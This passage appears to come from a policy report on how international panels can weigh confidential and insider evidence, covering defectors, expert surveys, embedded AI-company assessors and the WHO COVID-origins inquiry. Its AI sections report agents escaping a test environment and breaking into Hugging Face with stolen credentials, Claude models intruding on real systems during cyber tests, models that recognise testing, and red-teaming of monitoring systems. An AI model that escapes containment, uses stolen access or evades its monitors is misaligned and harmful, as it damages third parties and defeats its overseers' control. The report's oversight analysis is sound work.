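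The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an American pro-business legal group, complains that IARC excludes people with industry ties while letting in those with links to environmental campaigns and lawsuits. The 2015 review of the weedkiller glyphosate partly answers this complaint, because IARC did apply its specialist rule to an advocate. Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist, attended as an invited specialist because the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, paid him part-time. But Portier had chaired the advisory group that recommended reviewing glyphosate, and soon after the working group called it a probable carcinogen, he agreed to advise lawyers on glyphosate lawsuits. The specialist rule restricts what a person does at one meeting, but not who picks the topic or what the person does afterwards.

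The foundation also objects that IARC keeps its deliberations confidential and does not disclose votes. This objection is fair for specialists in particular, because readers can see their declared interests but not what they told the group.

IARC can keep specialists out of the drafting because its groups rely on published or publicly available studies that their members are competent to read. A panel on AI or warheads would want a specialist for her unpublished knowledge. If none of the voting members could test her answers, those answers might determine the finding even though she had no vote. The panel could reduce that risk by inviting specialists from rival employers, sending them the same written questions and publishing their answers wherever the law allows.

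### Retired designers and defectors

Former staff do not need an employer's permission to help a panel, although they are still bound by secrecy duties and pre-publication review. Several were members of the 2012 test-ban committee, but former staff have also been useful as outside authors. In 1987, five people who had worked on weapons at Los Alamos wrote a paper for a task force on nuclear terrorism. One of them, Carson Mark, had led the laboratory's theoretical division for more than twenty years. The five concluded that a group with no experience of bomb-making could build a crude device if it obtained the material and met several other conditions. The group would need at least three or four specialists from different fields, and probably more.

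The five could not publish the design details that would have supported this because they were classified. Readers had to rely on the five's careers and on the fact that they described the difficulties as well as the possibility. The Livermore experiment with young physicists supports the claim about design, but neither source shows how likely a real group would be to finish building a weapon.

Ken Alibek's testimony shows how much a defector's reliability can vary from one claim to the next. He was first deputy head of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the Soviet bioweapons programme, and he moved to the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard* (1999) he described a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. He had run the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk himself, and American visitors later saw its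 enormous fermenters. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute who defected to Britain in 1989, had already described Biopreparat to a different intelligence service.

Alibek's other claims were much shakier. He suggested that scientists had combined smallpox with the Ebola virus, but he had not done this work himself and other specialists doubted it. By then he also had a commercial interest in the subject. In 2007 the Los Angeles Times reported that Alibek, or organisations that hired him, had received about $28 million in federal grants and contracts, and that he had put his name to a dietary supplement for the immune system. None of this shows that he lied, but a panel should have treated his warnings about other people's laboratories much more cautiously than his description of his own factory, especially once those warnings helped to pay his salary.

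Defectors can be most valuable for the documents they lead to. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons on his orders. This turned out to be broadly right, but the inspectors had good reason to doubt him, because he had spent years deceiving them. American and British officials later cited what he had revealed about past production, but not his statement about the destruction. Iraq, worried about what he might disclose, handed over crates of papers that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. The inspectors could check those papers against other records.

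### Weighing a statement nobody can check

Insiders often have no documents to support their claims. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that a state laboratory has secretly made a vaccine-resistant strain of a dangerous virus. A former employee tells the panel that the strain exists, but she has nothing to back this up and the panel can't visit the laboratory. How much the panel should change its estimate depends on how much more likely she would be to say this if the strain existed than if it didn't.

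If she has nothing to gain, the panel might guess that she would say "yes" 80% of the time when the strain exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because she had misread rumours. In 100 such cases, the strain would exist in 30, and she would say "yes" in 24 of those. She would also say "yes" in 14 of the other 70. She would therefore be right in 24 of the 38 cases where she says "yes", so the panel should raise its estimate from 30% to about 63%.

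But if her new employer sells a treatment for the virus, and she would say "yes" 60% of the time even when there is no strain, she gives the same 24 correct alarms and also 42 false ones. When she says "yes", she is right in only 24 of 66 cases, or about 36%. The panel learns very little from that answer, because she would probably have given it anyway. It would learn more from a denial, which would cut the estimate to about 18%.

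The number of witnesses matters less than how independent they are. Two disinterested strangers who reach the same answer separately would raise the panel's confidence in it to about 87%. If the second witness is instead a colleague who half the time repeats the first witness's answer and otherwise judges for herself, their agreement raises it to only 72%. A colleague who always repeats the first witness adds nothing.

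A source from a rival institution is less likely to have heard the same rumour, and may have the opposite bias. For example, the witness whose employer sells the treatment might be joined by someone from a rival laboratory that would lose money if the danger were real. This second witness would be reluctant to confirm that the strain exists, and might say "yes" 60% of the time if it did and 10% if it didn't. If both witnesses said "yes", the estimate would rise to 77%, mostly because of the second witness's answer.

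| Who says that the strain exists | Chance of hearing this if it does | Chance of hearing this if it doesn't | The panel's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disinterested insider | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| One insider whose employer gains from alarm | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Two disinterested strangers | 64% | 4% | 87% |
| Two disinterested colleagues, one repeating the other half the time | 72% | 12% | 72% |
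| An insider who gains from alarm and a rival who loses by it | 48% | 6% | 77% |

The percentages in the middle columns are guesses, and small changes to them can shift the result considerably. If the disinterested insider were right 70% of the time instead of 80%, and wrong 30% instead of 20%, her "yes" would raise the panel's estimate only to 50%. A panel should write down its guesses before it hears the witness, so that it can't adjust them afterwards to suit an answer it likes.

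In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two serving Anthropic employees backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team and was writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees were more concerned.

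These three are good witnesses to what Anthropic's staff believe, because they observe this every day, but much weaker witnesses to whether the risk is really above 10%. All three had worked at one company, and researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reported that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think alike. Some added that the people who join the leading companies are "deep believers" to begin with. The witnesses' interests are also hard to tell, because talk of extinction might frighten investors just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, or it might advertise how powerful its models were.

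Agreement across rival companies is better evidence. In July 2026, staff of the leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories, had 1,134 names on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 people had signed anonymously. The worry was therefore not confined to one company. The signatures should not be counted as 1,134 separate judgements, though, because people could see who had already signed, and researchers like Coxon move between these employers.

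### Probabilities without names

Insiders can sometimes give an estimate of risk more safely than they can explain it. An analyst or engineer who could never describe the evidence may be willing to estimate the likelihood of a disaster in a survey if nobody can trace the answer to her.

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), and 85 replied. The respondents included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA. Lugar published the names but did not attribute the answers. He left out officials then serving in the administration, partly because some of the questions were provocative, so the insiders were mostly former staff.

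The median respondent gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The average was higher, at 29.2%, because a few people gave very high answers, including four who said 100%. Over the same ten years, the median estimate was 20% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 15% for a chemical one and 40% for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

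None of these attacks had happened when *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) re-examined the survey. That proves the four who were certain wrong, but is only weak evidence against the rest. If the four medians had been exactly right and the risks independent of one another, the chance of a decade with no such attack would still have been about one in three. The respondents' forecasts of new nuclear-armed states are easier to judge. The median was two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no other state became nuclear-armed within the twenty years.

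Lugar had warned that he was not conducting a scientific poll. He and his staff chose the experts, whom one of his aides described as "elites", and Booker and colleagues found that most of the documents citing the survey ignored his caution. An environmental group's headline turned his figure of roughly 70% for any kind of attack within ten years into a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism. In an appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) also quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. About four-fifths of Lugar's respondents wanted their own country to spend more on stopping the spread of weapons, and none thought it spent too much. It is unknown whether the weapons scientists were more alarmed than the diplomats, because Lugar's office refused to give researchers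 the individual answers, citing privacy.

Surveys on AI offer only a limited comparison of insiders with outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, runs a panel called LEAP that regularly questions more than 300 experts. *Introducing LEAP* reports that computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave significantly different forecasts in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparison shows little about the staff of leading developers.

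The heads of those companies expected much faster progress than LEAP's expert panel did. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. Later that year LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the world in 2030. On average they expected 23% to choose the rapid-progress scenario.

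Field and colleagues found a clearer gap between company researchers and academics in 25 anonymous interviews in 2025. Most of the seven researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while the nine academics more often expected major obstacles. The four former company researchers were divided. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which fits the company researchers' view better. However, 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part, and those who did may have been the most interested in the idea.

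Hubinger is far more pessimistic about catastrophe than LEAP's experts, having given a higher probability to a worse outcome within a much shorter time. In mid-2026 the median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, even if AI progressed rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The figures were 1% and 2% if progress was slow.

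The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports an anonymised survey of national-security professionals, including retired generals or admirals and former under secretaries. Four in ten saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. The institute noted that its respondents strongly favoured mandatory regulation in private, while few in the field called for it in public. If so, the anonymous survey recorded views that open testimony would have missed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the survey, so the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions deserve scrutiny.

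These surveys define catastrophe differently, so comparing their results can be misleading. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in that survey, even if nobody died.

The people best placed to know what AI models can do seem to have been largely absent from assessments of AI-assisted biological attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts, from leading biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and similar places, and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could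 match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Researchers found this out by giving o3 the test, which didn't require a company insider because the model was public.

Hands-on experience has not guaranteed accuracy either. A trial with 153 novices tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people beforehand to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

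| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts came in between. The gap could be partly chance, since there were only 17 virologists, but its direction is surprising. People who know how much skill laboratory work takes might be expected to doubt novices the most. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten what it was like to be a novice. Learning the result led 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey to lower their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, and nine to raise it.

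A panel that runs its own survey should therefore include some questions that a test or an event will soon answer, so that it can see which groups deserve more weight on the remaining questions. It should also ask respondents what kind of employer they have, and publish the results for each group. That is practical for AI companies, which employ thousands of researchers. In a field as small as warhead design, "former laboratory director" might be enough to identify someone, and the panel would have to merge groups until the label no longer did so. The questions may need protecting too. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers of the 2022 tournament on existential risks kept engineered pathogens out of the main contest because of information hazards, and asked about them in a separate survey that did not include the main contest's months of shared discussion.

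## Independent assessors inside AI companies

A survey can collect what AI company staff believe, but not the test results behind their beliefs. Since 2025, a few companies have let outsiders inspect some of those results. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access to a company and agreed rights to publish. As in MEDEA and JASON, independent specialists get access to secret information and report on it, but here a company owns the information and can end the arrangement.

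### From finished models to internal files

Outside assessors began by testing the models themselves. Since GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. The company reported in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it gave assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. Testing a model lets assessors measure what it can do, but not how well the company supervises it.

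Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the worst failures may happen before release. A model pursuing aims its developers did not intend could tamper with the training of its successor while only company staff were using it. Safety also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they are safe.

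Apollo wanted fuller access, so it had an interest in making this case. But an incident in July 2026 supports its argument. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

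By then, METR had been gaining more access to Anthropic's internal workings for a year. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

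### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

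Anthropic keeps some information private because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. Readers have much more reason to accept a redaction made for the first reason. Anthropic said it cut parts of METR's November findings on AI progress because the information could speed up other developers, which fits both reasons. It would be more helpful if Anthropic marked every redaction with its reason and let METR say whether it agreed.

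OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose assessors have described their terms in most detail.

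| Arrangement | Length | What the assessors can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Much of what an employee can see | Their own conclusions, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Reports that can also explain the limits on their work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Results on released models only, subject to redactions |

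Apollo Research has sent six people to work as embedded evaluators, and METR has also sent people to Anthropic. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its evaluators will look for signs that models try to subvert their own safety training or that of their successors. They will also examine whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt.

The OpenAI arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the access he had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds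 Good Evaluators* (2026), concedes that this may well be true but points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He approves of the four organisations it chose.

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that what an assessor can learn depends on many small decisions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. It pays for computing but not for the assessors' time. Transluce can appeal to executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The list takes little effort and is useful because readers can better judge a favourable finding if they know which files the assessors never saw.

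The restriction on unreleased models does more harm. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it may not publish results about it. Apollo argues that some of the gravest risks arise in such models. The board's committee will get the complete findings and has the authority to act on them, but a risk panel reading the public version would learn nothing about the model it most needs to understand.

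### What the assessors found

METR had only limited access when it wrote its best-known criticism of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the company's August report. They had none of the access that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments.

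Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

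The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could therefore form too favourable a view of the safeguards, whether or not Anthropic had good reasons for each omission. The reviewers needed only one confidential document to discover this, but finding out how often the monitoring failed would require the logs and probably some experiments.

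Anthropic also found a mistake of its own because it had to give outsiders a complete set of files. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Its search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in them in August while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR had not yet analysed anything at that point.

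During its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This disclosure had limits, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, get access to companies' models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with the American body in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within a business day. The British institute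 tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with help that ordinary users don't get, such as being able to see the reasoning of the program that screens requests.

The institutes can also test a model with its protections switched off. In 2026 the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the institute had left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

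The institute published an incident report on 4 August, although the episode was awkward for it too, and has since changed its practice. In October it released a further investigation alongside Anthropic's own. Readers could then compare the account of Anthropic, which had a reason to defend the model, with that of the institute, which had a reason to defend the test. Few other disputes about confidential AI evidence have allowed such a comparison.

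### Questions about nuclear weapons

When the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic worked together, the agency could not show the company's engineers how warheads work, and Anthropic had promised to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic first supplied a model that the agency's specialists could test on a top-secret computer system. The agency then wrote a list it could share with Anthropic of signs that separate worrying questions from harmless ones about, say, reactors or cancer treatment.

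Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, and tested it on several hundred artificial examples. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was right about 96% of the time, catching 94.8% of the weapons questions and raising no false alarms.

These results are good, but the test was small. If a test includes 100 harmless questions and none sets off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean many false alarms among millions of ordinary conversations. Anthropic later found that the classifier had flagged some conversations about the news during a period of tension in the Middle East. Heidy Khlaif of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a different concern, telling Wired in 2025 that a model that had never learned sensitive weapons data might do badly in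 the agency's tests, and that this would not show the tests were thorough.

Outsiders cannot examine the list of signs, so they have to trust the agency that it covers the right subjects. Still, the agency gave the company a way to recognise dangerous questions without giving it the answers. The warhead designer on an international panel could not do this, because they may not even confirm whether a web page is accurate. A biodefence laboratory could try the same exchange for pathogens, but would find it harder, because the methods for making a virus more dangerous overlap heavily with those for studying vaccines.

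### The OpenAI dismissals

Assessors need to talk to staff as well as read documents and logs, which don't contain everything they need to know. These conversations can be risky for staff, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had done so. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dismissed researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni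 had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was. Companies need such policies, and an employee can break one while talking to someone he is allowed to talk to. But outsiders can't tell from these statements which side is right. METR received Korbak's messages, so an independent investigator could at least establish what he told METR.

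Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful with assessors. METR relied partly on interviews in its 2025 review and in its work on the pace of progress at Anthropic, and interviewees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. A rule could protect staff for anything they tell an assessor within the agreed scope, and send any complaint about the handling of information to someone outside their chain of command. That would help more than general assurances that the company welcomes dissent.

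### Resident bank examiners

Amodei justified embedded assessors by comparing them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work on the premises of the banks they oversee. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. American bank examiners have powers that METR lacks. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot ask them to leave, and deliberately obstructing an examination is a crime. The regulator can also fine a bank, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice.

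Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too closely tied to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR as a whole would probably have to step aside under the independence standards that apply to accountants auditing a company.

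The criticism was made a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the ban on vetoes addresses a small part of it. METR's October review also sharply criticised Anthropic at a time when the company could have blocked publication, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is not short of money. But friendship and the wish to be invited back can affect judgement without any payment, and legal powers do not necessarily prevent this. The New York Fed's supervisors had such powers and were still affected.

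Bank examiners are also less open than METR. Their reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator, whereas METR exists largely to publish. The resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations would be a better model for Anthropic. Federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of their findings. An operator that refused inspectors entry would risk its licence.

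The nearest equivalent for AI is in the EU. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can demand access to it, including its source code. It can fine a company that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, and it may use this one sparingly, but an assessor it appoints would not have to rely on the company's goodwill for access.

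### Using the findings in an international assessment

An international panel can cite whatever embedded assessors publish. The UK AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and has a partnership with METR, which also gives technical help to the European AI Office, the body that enforces the AI Act. Because of these connections, writers will probably hear of a finding early, but the connections don't entitle anyone to see the confidential evidence. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename (METR, 2026). Most of METR's own staff would therefore be unable to answer a panel's questions about those models.

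A better starting point is the method in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR published one report covering all four. It plans to repeat this periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. A panel that reports every year could agree its questions with METR beforehand and get answers to the same questions from each company.

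The approval step would still let a company remove an embarrassing fact. A panel could ask for a clause allowing assessors to answer the panel's written questions. The company could cut details from the answers but would have to say that it had done so. The panel would also need to avoid counting one assessor's opinion several times. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so similar conclusions about the two could reflect METR's assumptions as much as the companies' practices. A second organisation with similar access, such as Apollo, would be a useful check.

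The largest gap is in which companies are covered. METR's listed past partners in its pilot risk assessments are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all American-owned. A UN panel that relied on such findings would know much more about the weaknesses of American companies than of Chinese ones, and governments on either side could use that to discredit it. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, so outsiders can test those thoroughly, but they can't test unreleased models or the companies' monitoring. Chinese companies may be as reluctant to admit an American nonprofit as Anthropic would be to admit a Chinese one. Assessors from several countries, using the same tests and publishing under the same rules, would be easier to accept, but they would have to persuade each company separately unless governments required access.

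## Secret evidence in international bodies

JASON's scientists could read warhead files because a single government owned the files, vetted the readers and could prosecute anyone who leaked them. An international panel has no single government that can do all this. The United Nations marks some of its own papers confidential and expects its staff to protect them, but it cannot clear anyone to read a member state's secrets.

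NATO members share secrecy markings and handling rules, but each member still vets its own citizens, and the others accept the result because they trust the vetting. American, Chinese and Russian members of a panel would not have that trust in one another's vetting. American officials would assume that anything they showed a Chinese member would reach Beijing, and they would have some reason to, since a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work. Chinese officials would be just as wary of an American who held a US security clearance.

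Intelligence services also follow a rule against passing on a partner's information without the partner's permission. A government that wants to help an international panel may therefore need its partners' consent to share some of what it holds. Rivals do sometimes exchange data, as the United States and Russia did with their Arctic Ocean records, but only after each has decided that the data are no longer worth keeping secret.

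### The origins of COVID-19

The panel searching for the source of the COVID-19 pandemic needed secret information from several states at once. The WHO set up this panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, in 2021, with 27 members serving in a personal capacity. They included virologists, epidemiologists, a Canadian biosafety inspector and the head of a Swiss biosafety centre, so the group could have interpreted a laboratory's safety records.

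The group met 52 times and published the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* in June 2025. It considered infection from animals the best supported explanation. About a third of the known patients from December 2019 had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals, and researchers had found genetic traces of several possible host species there. But the closest known bat viruses, which match about 96 to 97% of the genome, are too distant to be the direct source, and nobody has found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak.

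The group needed records that only Chinese institutions held to assess the possibility of a laboratory accident. The WHO asked China for staff health records, safety audits and interviews at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre. It also asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and more detail on the animals in the markets. Institute representatives had told an earlier WHO mission that they followed proper procedures, but the mission did not carry out an inspection. China refused the requests about its laboratories and proposed similar investigations in other countries. In April 2025 it declared its own part of the work finished and attributed the outbreak to frozen goods from abroad.

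The group therefore could neither confirm nor exclude an accident. Its failure to find evidence of one is only weak evidence against an accident, because it never saw the records most likely to contain such evidence. China's refusal is also only weak evidence for an accident, since a state might refuse foreign inspectors on principle. As at Sverdlovsk, the state with the strongest motive to deny an accident controlled the evidence, and the WHO had no right to enter a laboratory without that state's consent.

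The group had no raw data from any other source either. It read the public versions of American intelligence assessments. In the 2021 version, four agencies leaned towards natural infection with low confidence and one towards a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, but none supplied its data. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, told reporters that the intelligence reports "tended to be very speculative" (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025, *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2*). That fairly describes what she had read, but agencies remove much of their evidence before they publish, so the group could not know whether the classified versions were any better.

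Of the 27 members, 23 signed the findings. Yungui Yang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia's Pasteur Institute, Sowath Ly of Cambodia's Pasteur Institute and Carlos Morel of Brazil asked not to be listed as authors, and Morel resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman of Cuba signed, but a footnote records that she disagreed with considering a laboratory accident at all. The published text gives no reasons for the four withdrawals, so readers can't tell whether these members objected on scientific grounds or were reluctant to sign something a government would dislike. A panel could ask members who withdraw to explain why in writing, though a member under pressure from home might not be free to give the real reason.

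### The German review

In March 2025 German newspapers reported that the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had concluded in 2020 that the virus probably came from an accident at the Wuhan institute. The probability most often quoted is 80–95%, but Free Malaysia Today's *German spy agency concludes Covid virus likely leaked from lab* (2025) gives 80–90%. The BND had reportedly combined public data with the results of an operation code-named Saaremaa and found signs of risky experiments and breaches of safety rules.

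Chancellor Angela Merkel's office kept the assessment secret and did not inform the WHO, according to press reports summarised in a parliamentary question in Lower Saxony's state parliament. In late 2024, under her successor, the government asked outside scientists to examine it. They included Lars Schaade, the head of Germany's public health institute, and Christian Drosten, a Berlin virologist who was also a member of the WHO's group.

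The BND's summary impressed Drosten, but the service had not given the scientists its source data, so he told reporters that he could not make a scientific judgement. He still thought a natural origin more likely on the public evidence (blue News' *Investigation into the origins of the coronavirus pandemic should be shared* (2025)). DW (2025), the German broadcaster, quoted him as saying that it would be impossible for the scientists to produce a written report. The reviewers had received the BND's conclusions without the means to check them, which is less access than members of MEDEA or JASON usually got.

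Drosten had also signed an open letter in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that condemned suggestions that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. He may well have judged the new material fairly, but sceptics would have found any verdict easier to accept if the government had also named a reviewer known to lean the other way.

His seat on both panels did not help the WHO. If he had learned anything secret in Berlin, he could hardly have repeated it to colleagues from China, Russia and two dozen other countries. He signed a text recording the WHO's unsuccessful request to his own government.

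German institutions then closed off the other routes to an answer:

| Date | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Parliament's intelligence oversight panel | It complained that the government should have told it earlier, and expected the public to hear the outcome once the review ended |
| April 2025 | A newspaper publisher, in court | The Federal Administrative Court rejected its questions, including one about a virologist's security clearance |
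| By June 2025 | The WHO | Germany replied that its report was still in preparation |
| July 2025 | Opposition members of parliament | The government refused to describe the review's findings, even in a classified answer |

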